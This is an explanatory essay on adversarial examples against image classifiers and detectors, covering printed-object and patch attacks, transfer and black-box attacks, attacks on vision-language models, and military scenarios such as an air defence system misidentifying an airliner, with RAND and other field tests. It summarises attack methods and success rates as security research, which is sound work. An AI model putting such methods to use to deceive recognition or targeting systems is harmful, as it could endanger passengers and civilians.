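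They then had two of the objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each from different positions. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints every time.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

People could still see that the objects were a turtle and a baseball. The experiment showed that a physical object can mislead a classifier from many angles, but only under favorable conditions. The experimenters knew everything about the classifier and controlled the whole surface of a small object. The distance to the camera varied by only about a fifth in the simulated views. The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside the range its user planned for, and a wider range generally requires a more noticeable change to the surface.

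Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a conspicuous printed sticker that could sit anywhere in a scene. The network VGG16 was 97 per cent confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. With the sticker next to the banana, it was 99 per cent confident that the photograph showed a toaster. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, worked much less well. They pointed out that an adversary doesn't need to hide a change if nobody checks the images, and that a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

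Brown and colleagues thought the attack works because the network has to give one label to a scene that may contain several things, so it learns to label whichever stands out most. They expected that a detector, which labels each object separately, would call the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the other objects, but they did not test this. If they were right, results from whole-image classifiers overstate how well a patch would work against a system that first picks out objects and then classifies each one, as many ATR systems do.

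### Why one chosen wrong answer is harder

The success rate for the printed turtle depends on how success is defined. The classifier was wrong in 98 of 100 photographs, but it gave the label the experimenters wanted in 82. For the baseball, the figures were 90 and 59.

A targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one against the same image. Let $d_t$ be the smallest change that makes the model answer with the wrong class $t$. An adversary who accepts any error needs only the smallest of these values:

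$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = \min_{t} d_t \le d_{\text{targeted}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat raw scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". An adversary who wants any wrong answer has to overcome a lead of 1, and will probably get "dog". An adversary who wants "truck" has to overcome a lead of 5 without raising "dog" further. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a change that raises one score may accidentally raise another, a difficulty that grows with the number of classes.

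Their fooling images for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show the effect. When they fed random noise to a network trained on these photographs, about half of the false alarms were "frog" and none were "airplane". When they adjusted the noise towards a chosen class, one adjustment always produced "frog" or "truck" but produced "airplane" only 24.7 per cent of the time. Each attempt took so little computation that they could repeat it until it worked. A low success rate per attempt is therefore only a minor obstacle on a computer, but it would matter more to someone who had a single chance with a physical object.

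How much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one depends on the label. If the adversary wants the class that the model most easily confuses with the true one, the two attacks are the same. Athalye and colleagues picked their labels at random, so "rifle" was a demanding choice for a turtle. When the model did not label the turtle "rifle", it often chose a related class, such as "revolver" or "holster". An attack that can use any label from a group of related classes is therefore easier than one that needs a specific label, but harder than an untargeted attack.

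### Attacks on a model the adversary cannot inspect

An adversary without access to a model can build a substitute, make an adversarial example for it and hope that the example also fools the original. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports a large study of this transfer between ImageNet models. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted examples made with existing methods rarely caused a second model to give the chosen label. The study also introduced a method that attacks several models at once. Targeted examples made this way transferred at a high rate, and some misled Clarifai.com, a commercial service, without access to its model.

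The difference may arise because the two models draw similar but not identical boundaries between classes. An image altered so that one model no longer labels it "cat" will probably fool the other too, but the second model may give it a different wrong label. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an example from a set of digits, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since ten classes leave only nine wrong answers.

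Fooling images transferred less often between networks that differed more. Nguyen and colleagues found that two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64 per cent of such images, while AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to about 20 per cent. High confidence transferred even less often. Both AlexNets gave the same label with at least 99 per cent confidence for only 6 per cent of the images.

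Attacks lose more of their effect when they are made into physical objects. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a phone app they had not designed it for. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

An adversary can also test a model directly if it is open to the public. In December 2017, MIT students altered an image a little at a time until Google's Cloud Vision service classified a group of skiers as a dog, as Morris (2017) reported in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*. They had no access to the service's code, but the method requires submitting images and seeing the results, which the operator of a closed system can prevent. Morris cautioned that the students had altered digital pictures, not real scenes.

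### Competing explanations

When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily changed a picture in a harmful direction, the wrong answer persisted over a long stretch. This would not happen if adversarial examples lay in tiny, isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. In their account, the pockets were so rare that random testing never finds them, but so densely scattered that every picture has one nearby.

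Several findings support the linearity explanation. Simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and a single step based on a linear approximation misleads deep networks most of the time. Linearity also accounts for transfer, because models that learn similar weights from similar data will be misled by similar changes. A strongly nonlinear model, which responds only to inputs close to what it has learned, still misread 55 per cent of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2 per cent. It was also a poor classifier in general, so it could not replace deep networks.

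*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but proposed an alternative based on the tilt of the border between classes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave more direct evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region or close to it. In the paper's experiments, the path between them crossed many regions, and more than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic of the worked example still holds, but a real network behaves less like one long sum than the explanation assumes.

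Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy and nothing else, so it will use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. In their terms, a feature $f$ is a number computed from an image $x$, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

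$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature is useful but "non-robust" if it helps the model classify ordinary images and an adversary can turn it against the model with a change that people do not notice.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every picture looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. A person who learned from the same set would call every dog a cat, but the new network was far more accurate.

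| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because everything a person could learn from those pictures points to the wrong answer. The network must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and what it learned also held for ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered the non-robust features out of a training set. Ordinary training on what remained produced a classifier that resisted small changes much better. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that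 the classifier also became less accurate on natural images.

This account explains transfer well, since two models trained on similar photographs will find similar hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this and found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the ones most often misled by transferred examples. They did not claim to have found the only cause, and they cited an example by Preetum Nakkiran of adversarial changes that involve no useful features.

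*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are features of the world, though it grants that the idea that they are explains why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer. People can sometimes perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people looked at images from two attack methods and agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance would predict.

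A third explanation concerns texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes pictures that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People identify such pictures by shape, but a standard ImageNet network labelled one "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on pictures with altered textures, so the bias comes more from the training images than from the network's design. Nguyen and colleagues had seen hints of this earlier. Their fooling images often repeated one motif many times, which raised the network's confidence even though no real object looks like that.

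The elephant skin is plainly visible, so the experiment does not by itself explain why invisible changes work. It does show that networks can classify ordinary photographs correctly in a way that people do not, which is also the central claim of Ilyas and colleagues. The explanations are largely compatible, because linearity describes how small changes add up and the work on features and texture describes what those changes act on. In the Verge article, Nicolas Papernot, then a graduate student at Pennsylvania State University, gave a more general reason: engineers train classifiers to perform well on average, but security depends on the worst case.

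### Whether newer models still have the weakness

The networks in these experiments are old. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. These models are much more capable, but they still use a neural network to turn an image into numbers, and researchers keep finding small changes that mislead them.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews earlier attacks of this kind. In one, changing each pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, was enough to control a model's caption. In another, researchers without access to the internals of Google's Bard chatbot got it to misdescribe images 22 per cent of the time. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers gain a lot from access to a model's internals.

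Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 report that the problem persists. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* describes an attack that focuses on the part of the model that processes images. It worked on several models and took less computing power than attacking the whole system. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* concludes that engineers should not assume a model is safe even against changes below 4/255, or about 1.6 per cent of the brightness range. Its targeted attack replaced what the model reported with something the researchers had chosen. The attack required full access to the model, and the researchers did not test whether it transfers to other models or still works after the image is recompressed. They therefore regard it as a threat mainly to models that have public weights and receive image files directly.

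The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim in its title about the type of network used in most of the early experiments. Thirteen years after the work of Szegedy and colleagues, the white-box weakness is well established in both old and new models. There is less evidence that an adversary can succeed when they want one particular answer, cannot inspect the model and can alter only a physical object.

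## The airliner scenario enters defence debate, 2017 to 2022

Will Roper, who ran technology and purchasing for the US Air Force, recalls in *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, an interview with the Washington research institute CSIS, that the Pentagon tried automatic target recognition in the 1970s and again in the 1980s and 1990s. The attempts "all failed", and officials grew tired of the subject. Interest revived after 2012, when neural networks became very good at classifying photographs. But by the end of 2017, researchers had misled such networks with a printed turtle and a sticker, so the armed forces were taking up a technology with a publicly known weakness.

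### What the Pentagon was worried about

In February 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. Hava Siegelmann, its first manager, admitted in The Sociable's *We paid little attention to vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms* (2019) that "we've rushed ahead" without much thought for how an adversary might deceive machine learning systems. Iriarte (2019) reports in *DARPA aims to develop defenses to thwart attempts to deceive machine learning* that defences built against particular attacks remained vulnerable to any attack their designers had not planned for.

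DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, adds that successful attacks required less and less knowledge of the model, which matters because a wartime adversary would rarely have inside access. DARPA's *Defending against adversarial artificial intelligence* (2019) says the programme would start with images and move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors. When DARPA (2021) restated the danger, it gave two examples of possible harm, an altered content recommendation and a disrupted self-driving car, neither of which involved a weapon.

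The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded their AI Accelerator in the same year as GARD. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reports that the Air Force provided $15 million a year and that the accelerator's researchers looked for vulnerabilities and ways to remove them. This work mattered to the Air Force because it planned to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside its fighters under a project called Skyborg, and similar software might one day identify enemy aircraft by their heat or radar signatures. The Pentagon feared that an adversary could make such software detect targets that did not exist or miss real ones.

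Some of the interest was in attacking machine vision. In April 2020, DARPA asked for ideas on how to disrupt it when the attacker knows neither the model's design nor its training data.

Bruce Draper, who was running GARD by 2020, told Reim that deceiving software was an old form of warfare in a new setting. Camouflage tries to deceive human eyes, and now that software does more of the sensing, people are trying to deceive the software. He said of AI systems that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us", and mentioned texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found, using a picture of a cat with elephant skin, that image networks rely heavily on texture.

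The comparison is a good reason to expect attempts at deception, but it fits the airliner case poorly. Armies camouflage their own equipment to protect it, whereas an airline has no reason to make its aircraft look like a bomber. Someone else would have to do that, by altering the aircraft or interfering with the system that observes it.

### Roper's airliner

In June 2020, Roper said that MIT scientists could hold up an image that everyone would recognise as an airliner, and some of the world's best algorithms would classify it as a pig. Reim quotes the remark without naming the occasion, which was probably a Mitchell Institute event on 9 June. Janes' *US Air Force seeks hardened artificial intelligence algorithms to assist aircraft piloting* reports that Roper also called current AI fragile at that event. Davis's *Skyborg*, an article in the Air Force's magazine, quotes Roper as saying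 that confounding AI on the battlefield is "very easy to do".

The example shows that a model can misclassify an airliner that people identify correctly, but not that anyone can make a weapon classify an airliner as a military aircraft. A "pig" label would not lead an air defence crew to fire. Roper gave no details of the model and did not say how large the change was or whether the researchers had chosen "pig" in advance. He also did not claim that they had altered a real aircraft or used a military sensor.

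Roper may have remembered the example backwards. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of notes from an MIT course, shows a picture of a pig that a network classified as an airliner after an imperceptible change. Slides from a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine learning conference give the scores for the same example as 91 per cent "pig" before the change and 99 per cent "airliner" after it. Nobody has established that Roper had this picture in mind, and MIT researchers could easily have produced examples in both directions. The direction matters in air defence because software that misidentifies an attacker as an airliner may let the attacker through, while software that fails to recognise an airliner puts its passengers in danger.

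Roper explained the error by saying that a model has to make a choice when it encounters something new, and cannot detect that the choice is "shallow or forced". Softmax forces this kind of choice among the model's listed classes.

### Johnson and Krabill's scenario

The version with a military target had appeared five months earlier in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. It was the second of two scenarios that Johnson and Krabill labelled fictional. James Johnson studies nuclear strategy, and Eleanor Krabill was then a graduate student at the same institute in Monterey, California.

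In their scenario, State A launches a cyber attack on State B's autonomous sensors and target recognition software. A weapon under human supervision then misidentifies a civilian object, "a commercial airliner, for example", as a military target. The supervisors do not notice the false imagery in time, and State B escalates by accident. Others may have described such a case before them. Johnson had already argued more generally, in *The AI-cyber nexus* (2019), that AI-enhanced cyber weapons would increase the risk of nuclear confrontation.

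In this scenario, State A breaks into a computer system and never touches the aircraft. This avoids the hardest part of a physical attack, because an intruder who can alter image files works under nearly the same conditions as the laboratory researchers. But an intruder with that much access might not need an adversarial example, since corrupting the system's output would have the same effect. The scenario is therefore as much about network security as about the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues discovered.

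To support the airliner scenario, Johnson and Krabill write that image recognition software often "hallucinates" objects that do not exist. That describes fooling images rather than misread objects. The 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle is the closer precedent, because the classifier mistook a harmless object for a dangerous one.

### From a mistaken strike to a war

Johnson and Krabill do not specify whose airliner State B attacks or who would respond. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) distinguishes several routes to a wider conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a line that it considers harmless but its opponent does not, accidental when someone uses a weapon incorrectly or without authority, and catalytic when a third party sets it off. A crew that fired on an airliner because of a false label would escalate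 by accident. If a third party had arranged the false label to start a war, the escalation would also be catalytic.

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Johnson imagines a group that deceives two nuclear-armed states so that each blames the other, and one of them strikes first. The article's scenarios involve false data and faked video, but no airliner. Combining them with the airliner case gives a sequence in which an adversary deceives a weapon's recognition system, the weapon destroys an airliner, governments dispute who is to blame, and one of them retaliates.

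Laboratory results show that, under favourable conditions, an adversary can make a recognition system give a wrong label of the adversary's choosing. There is also evidence that intruders can get into military equipment. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites malware that infected American MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones in 2011. Johnson and Krabill add that Chinese security researchers took remote control of a Tesla. None of these intruders made a military recognition system report a false target, so the claim that attacks on modern weapons would be "relatively easy to execute" is conjecture. RAND, an American research institute, later studied how feasible such deception would be.

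The mistaken strike is the step with the best evidence, because crews have shot down airliners after relying on one bad cue. In 2003, Patriot crews also fired because software had mislabelled their targets. It is uncertain whether a deceived image classifier would have that much influence over a decision to fire.

Governments have disputed the facts of shootdowns even when no tampering was involved. The US Navy at first said that Iran Air 655 had been descending, and ICAO could not complete its account of Korean Air Lines 007 until Russia released the flight recorders. These disputes were mostly about why a crew had fired. A deception would also raise the question of who had caused the error, and the evidence would be in the computers of the state that fired. That state would have a motive to claim that someone had tricked it, even if nobody had.

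Johnson and Krabill argue that nobody could detect and attribute such an attack in time. They cite the North American air defence command, whose operators have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an incoming attack. That figure applies to warning of an attack on North America, whereas a government that has lost an airliner can usually take days to decide how to respond.

Past shootdowns give little support to the retaliation step. No government responded to any of the six shootdowns between 1983 and 2020 with an open military attack on the state responsible. The most relevant case is Korean Air Lines 007, because the Soviet Union destroyed an American ally's airliner during a tense period of the Cold War and no war followed. Six cases cannot rule out a different outcome, and Johnson's argument concerns states that are already in a crisis and expect the worst of each other.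 His historical example is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. The United States did not attack in response, so the example supports his point about misperception better than his point about war.

Johnson's best evidence is a false news report from 2016, which claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded with a veiled threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry denied the story, and the matter went no further. Johnson accepts that there has never been a catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear conflict between two others. He also describes ways to stop one, such as a private assurance from one government to the other.

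A chain like this is less likely than any of its steps. If $D$ is the deception, $S$ the strike, $B$ the dispute over blame and $R$ the retaliation, then

$$P(\text{all four}) = P(D)\,P(S\mid D)\,P(B\mid D,S)\,P(R\mid D,S,B).$$

If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, which is generous to the argument, the whole chain would have a probability of about 6 per cent. A crisis could make all the steps more likely at once, because alert forces, short deadlines and mutual suspicion affect every step. If the chance of each step rose to 80 per cent, the probability of the whole chain would be 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Johnson's emphasis on crises is reasonable.

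Johnson and Krabill call AI's effect on nuclear security "largely theoretical", and Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* still relies on fictional scenarios set around Taiwan. The danger to passengers is much less speculative than the danger of nuclear war, because they would die at the second step whatever governments did next.

### People as a fail-safe

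Johnson and Krabill thought their false imagery would be unlikely to fool a human eye. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue for human control on the same grounds, since the small changes that make a network confuse a bus with an ostrich would never fool a person. They add that no software patch can remove the weakness, because it is inherent in current deep learning, and that an attack may need only cheap equipment. In one experiment, researchers used an ordinary projector to make a system misread a stop sign. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a person to take a real part in each decision, as a "fail-safe" against errors that the machine cannot detect.

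The argument depends on people and machines making different mistakes, so that one can catch the other's. People need not be more accurate than machines overall. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the compatible point that automation may reduce human error while adding new types of mistake.

Amoroso and colleagues concede that an adversary can also deceive software that only advises a person, and that its explanations are vulnerable too. They describe an experiment in which a slightly altered picture of a truck was still labelled "truck", but the system gave the cloudy sky as the reason. An operator who checked that explanation would have learned nothing useful about the decision.

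Their argument also overlooks the danger air defences pose to airliners. They write that purely defensive systems directed at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, are not considered problematic, because these weapons protect people by reacting faster than a human could. But air defences have killed airline passengers by mistake, and an aircraft that a weapon treats as an object may be carrying hundreds of people.

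In *Artificial Intelligence*, a prize-winning essay, Jatho and Kroll (2022), a US Navy commander and a computer scientist, object that teams of people and machines are also fragile. Their main example is the Vincennes. In their account, Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to a distant fighter. When asked about that number, an operator correctly answered that the aircraft was descending, but the crew took this report about the fighter to be about the airliner. The Department of Defense investigation described a different error, in which an operator misreported the airliner's own altitude.

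They also doubt that an operator under fire would question a machine with a good record. They imagine a system that is right 98 per cent of the time on tests where a trained person is right 88 per cent of the time. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the machine is right and the person wrong in 11.8 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.12), while the reverse happens in 1.8 per cent (0.88 × 0.02). When the two disagree, the machine is therefore right 87 per cent of the time, so an operator who defers to it is behaving sensibly.

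If an adversary's input cuts the machine's accuracy to 10 per cent and leaves the person's unchanged, the machine is right in only 1.5 per cent of disagreements, and deferring to it is almost always a mistake. The operator may have no way of knowing whether the machine has been deceived. Months of ordinary use will have taught the operator to defer to it, which is the wrong habit in the one case where the fail-safe matters.

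Operators also lose skills that software takes over, as the Patriot crews had. Jatho and Kroll warn that a system with many sensors may handle more data than its operator can absorb, which gives the operator another reason to trust it. More sensors make an adversary's task harder in one respect but also give the adversary more inputs to manipulate, and Jatho and Kroll consider the net effect an open question.

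Jatho and Kroll still see a role for people, and recommend testing the person and the machine together as one system. In chess, weak players with computers have beaten both grandmasters and the best programs. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because the player and the computer see the same board and no opponent can tamper with it. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes at most, and they worked from symbols and numbers rather than a picture of the aircraft. Even a clear view may not prevent a shootdown. If Gennadi Osipovich's account is accurate, he recognised Korean Air Lines 007 as a civil type and fired anyway.

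## Tests on aerial and radar images, 2018 to 2026

The argument over Roper's airliner rested mostly on experiments with ordinary photographs. Military sensors produce different images, so an attack that works on a picture of a banana may fail on them. A vehicle filmed from a drone may be only a few dozen pixels across, its apparent size changes as the drone climbs, and glare, dust or trees can obscure part of it. Radar images look even less like ordinary photographs.

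Researchers were testing adversarial examples on satellite and aerial images by 2018. That year, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that many papers on adversarial examples assumed unrealistic attackers. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, followed up on that criticism by examining what an enemy could do to American systems in practice.

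RAND imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, SAR and intercepted communications. Software sorts the data, and people review what it detects. The enemy can hide the asset, which causes false negatives, or set out decoys, which cause false positives and waste the reviewers' time. RAND studied only hiding and left deception for later work, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. Its main finding, that these attacks are less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research suggests, therefore covers only attempts to hide. Labeling an airliner a bomber is a false positive, and a more dangerous one than mistaking a decoy for the asset.

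### How much the adversary needs to know

RAND began with a small test on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers trained a simple network that classified 73 per cent of them correctly. They then attacked the network five times, each time assuming the adversary knew something different about it.

| What the adversary knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
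| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither the data nor the design | 18% |

An adversary who knew almost nothing about the model still made it nearly useless, and secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points. RAND nevertheless advises the Pentagon to protect its models and training data, because an adversary without them has to spend more to build a substitute.

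The test strongly favoured the adversary, who could alter every pixel of the image file and, because the attacks were untargeted, only had to cause a wrong label, not a particular one. RAND suspected that the black-box attack did well because CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a substitute model closely resembles the original. When the researchers blurred the adversary's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack weakened slightly, and the attacked model's accuracy rose from 18 to 20 per cent.

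### The flight test

RAND's researchers then drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet, with and without printed adversarial patches in the scene. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers attacked detectors trained on satellite images, aerial photographs of cars and drone footage of a Humvee.

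The patches worked very well in tests on a computer. Researchers score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds objects, outlines them accurately and avoids false alarms. The more effective of two patches cut the score from 0.45 to 0.00 on the aerial photographs and from 0.71 to 0.02 on the Humvee footage.

RAND's report describes this as detection falling to nearly zero, which is misleading for the Humvee model. That model's average recall, a measure of how many real objects it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. It probably still found most of the Humvees but also reported many that did not exist. "Humvee" was its only label, so each false alarm would have been a military vehicle where there was none. This side effect is the closest RAND's work comes to the airliner problem, but it happened only in image files, and the model did not mistake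 a civilian object for a military one.

The patches mostly failed outdoors. According to RAND's report, they interfered with detection at low heights, where a model might outline the Jeep as two objects instead of one, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues write that they could not find a single frame from the same flights in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep in two does not count as the intended effect.

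Hartnett and colleagues think the main problem was scale. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect completely. A drone that climbs from 50 to 400 feet changes the apparent size of an object far more than that. Designing a patch to tolerate changes in size did not help. Faulty printing was probably not the reason, because the printed patches again caused false detections when the researchers photographed them from close up with a phone. Patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

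Hartnett and colleagues trained each model for only one to eight hours, and none of the models was state of the art. They judged some results by eye and did not vary the conditions systematically. Even with no patch in view, the model trained on satellite images sometimes labelled the Jeep a building. The researchers suspect that an adversary with far more resources would still struggle to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

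RAND extended the result to realistic surveillance distances and estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field, which is too large to fit on an airliner. The estimate depends on the camera's distance and resolution, so it does not apply directly to an air defence camera pointed at a single aircraft.

### A printed patch that did work

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They filmed three cars from above with and without printed patches. The patches lowered the detector's average confidence that a car was present by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the patch. They concluded that physical attacks are "a realistic threat".

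That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A detector that loses some confidence still reports the car if its confidence stays above the threshold. In the digital tests, patches with random patterns lowered confidence by 22 to 51 per cent, so part of the effect came from covering some of the scene with any pattern. Du and colleagues report no outdoor trial with random patches, so it is hard to tell how much of the outdoor drop came from the adversarial design.

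Their results also show that digital tests are a poor guide to which attack will work outdoors. In digital tests, one of their two patch designs lowered confidence by 81 per cent and the other by 71. Outdoors, on two parked cars in sunlight, the first design lowered confidence by only 57 and 25 per cent, and the second by 75 and 72.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the outdoor results of Du and colleagues. Its table matches theirs figure for figure and credits them as the source, so it does not independently confirm them. Woo and Lee give the camera heights as about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet), so the patches still had some effect above the height at which RAND's had stopped working. The paper's digital results are new. Patches cut average precision from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11 per cent, while random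 patterns cut it to between 20 and 40 per cent.

The two experiments used different detectors, patches and terrain, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a printed patch can weaken detection from a few hundred feet at most, under conditions its designer planned for. Failed attacks may be less likely to be published. RAND's researchers could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the literature contains cherry-picked examples.

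### A correct identification every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long, because video gives the detector so many chances. Let $s$ be the share of frames in which the attack succeeds and $f$ the number of frames per second. The average time between correct identifications is

$$\frac{1}{f(1-s)} = \frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

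for a 99 per cent success rate and ordinary video at 30 frames per second. RAND thought this would be enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that the detector processes 30 frames a second and that frames fail independently. The chance that it fails in every frame for $t$ seconds would then be $s^{ft}$, which is about 5 per cent for ten seconds and one in 70 million for a minute.

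Real frames are correlated. Two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same, so a patch that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the attack works on every frame of 99 flights and on no frame of the hundredth. The success rate is still 99 per cent, but the vehicle stays hidden for 99 whole flights, and the correct frames all come in the hundredth flight instead of arriving every few seconds.

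The argument is even less reassuring for an airliner. One detection can be enough to reveal a hidden vehicle, but one frame labelled "airliner" among 99 labelled "bomber" would probably not change the system's overall classification. If a system instead raised an alarm whenever a single frame was labelled hostile, an attack that worked in only 1 per cent of frames would trigger the alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. Requiring the same label to persist for some time would stop most of those brief errors, but not an attack that worked in nearly every frame.

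### Changing the image instead of the object

An adversary who can alter the camera's output can attack without a printed patch. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes a test of this kind of attack at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The test used recordings of nine kinds of ground vehicle, seven of them military, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Each vehicle drove in a circle, so the camera recorded it from every side.

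They designed one faint pattern to lay over the whole of every frame, which untrained people would not notice, and gave the adversary full knowledge of the detector. A pattern designed on thermal recordings made at 1,500 metres cut average precision at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The reduction ranged from 78 per cent at 2,500 metres to 100 per cent at 4,500 metres, although at that distance the detector had barely worked to begin with. (The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95 per cent, but the detailed results put it at 90.)

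The attack also worked on vehicles it had not been designed for. Van Lier and colleagues designed a pattern using two vehicle types and tested it on the other seven, first with the same kind of recording and then with other kinds. The table shows the average reduction in precision.

| Pattern designed for | Thermal, day | Thermal, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
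| Thermal, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

A pattern designed for one type of camera was thus much less effective on another, or even on the same type at a different time of day. Each kind of recording had its own detector, so the drop probably reflects the change of detector as well as the change of image. A second camera of a different type therefore gives the deployer some protection, unless the adversary has prepared a pattern for it too.

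This is the closest experimental test of Johnson and Krabill's scenario, in which one state breaks into another's recognition software. It shows that an intruder who has the model and can alter the video could make a detector miss vehicles of different types, at different distances and angles. The intruder in the scenario has the harder task of making the system misidentify an aircraft that it still detects. Van Lier and colleagues consider a full-knowledge attack on a military system unlikely because of its layers of security, but potentially severe.

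RAND excluded such intrusions from its study because they require a cyberattack, and an enemy inside the network could launch more destructive attacks. That reasoning is sensible for an enemy who wants to win a battle, but weaker for someone who wants an air defence unit to shoot down an airliner by apparent mistake, since crashing the network would not achieve that.

### Radar images

RAND's radar test used a public collection of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, placed on larger backgrounds. The detector's average precision was 57 per cent. It fell to 32 per cent when the researchers added simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots in a radar image, to the vehicles. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect, so the loss came from obscuring the vehicles. Retraining the detector on images that included the reflectors brought its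 average precision back to 56 per cent.

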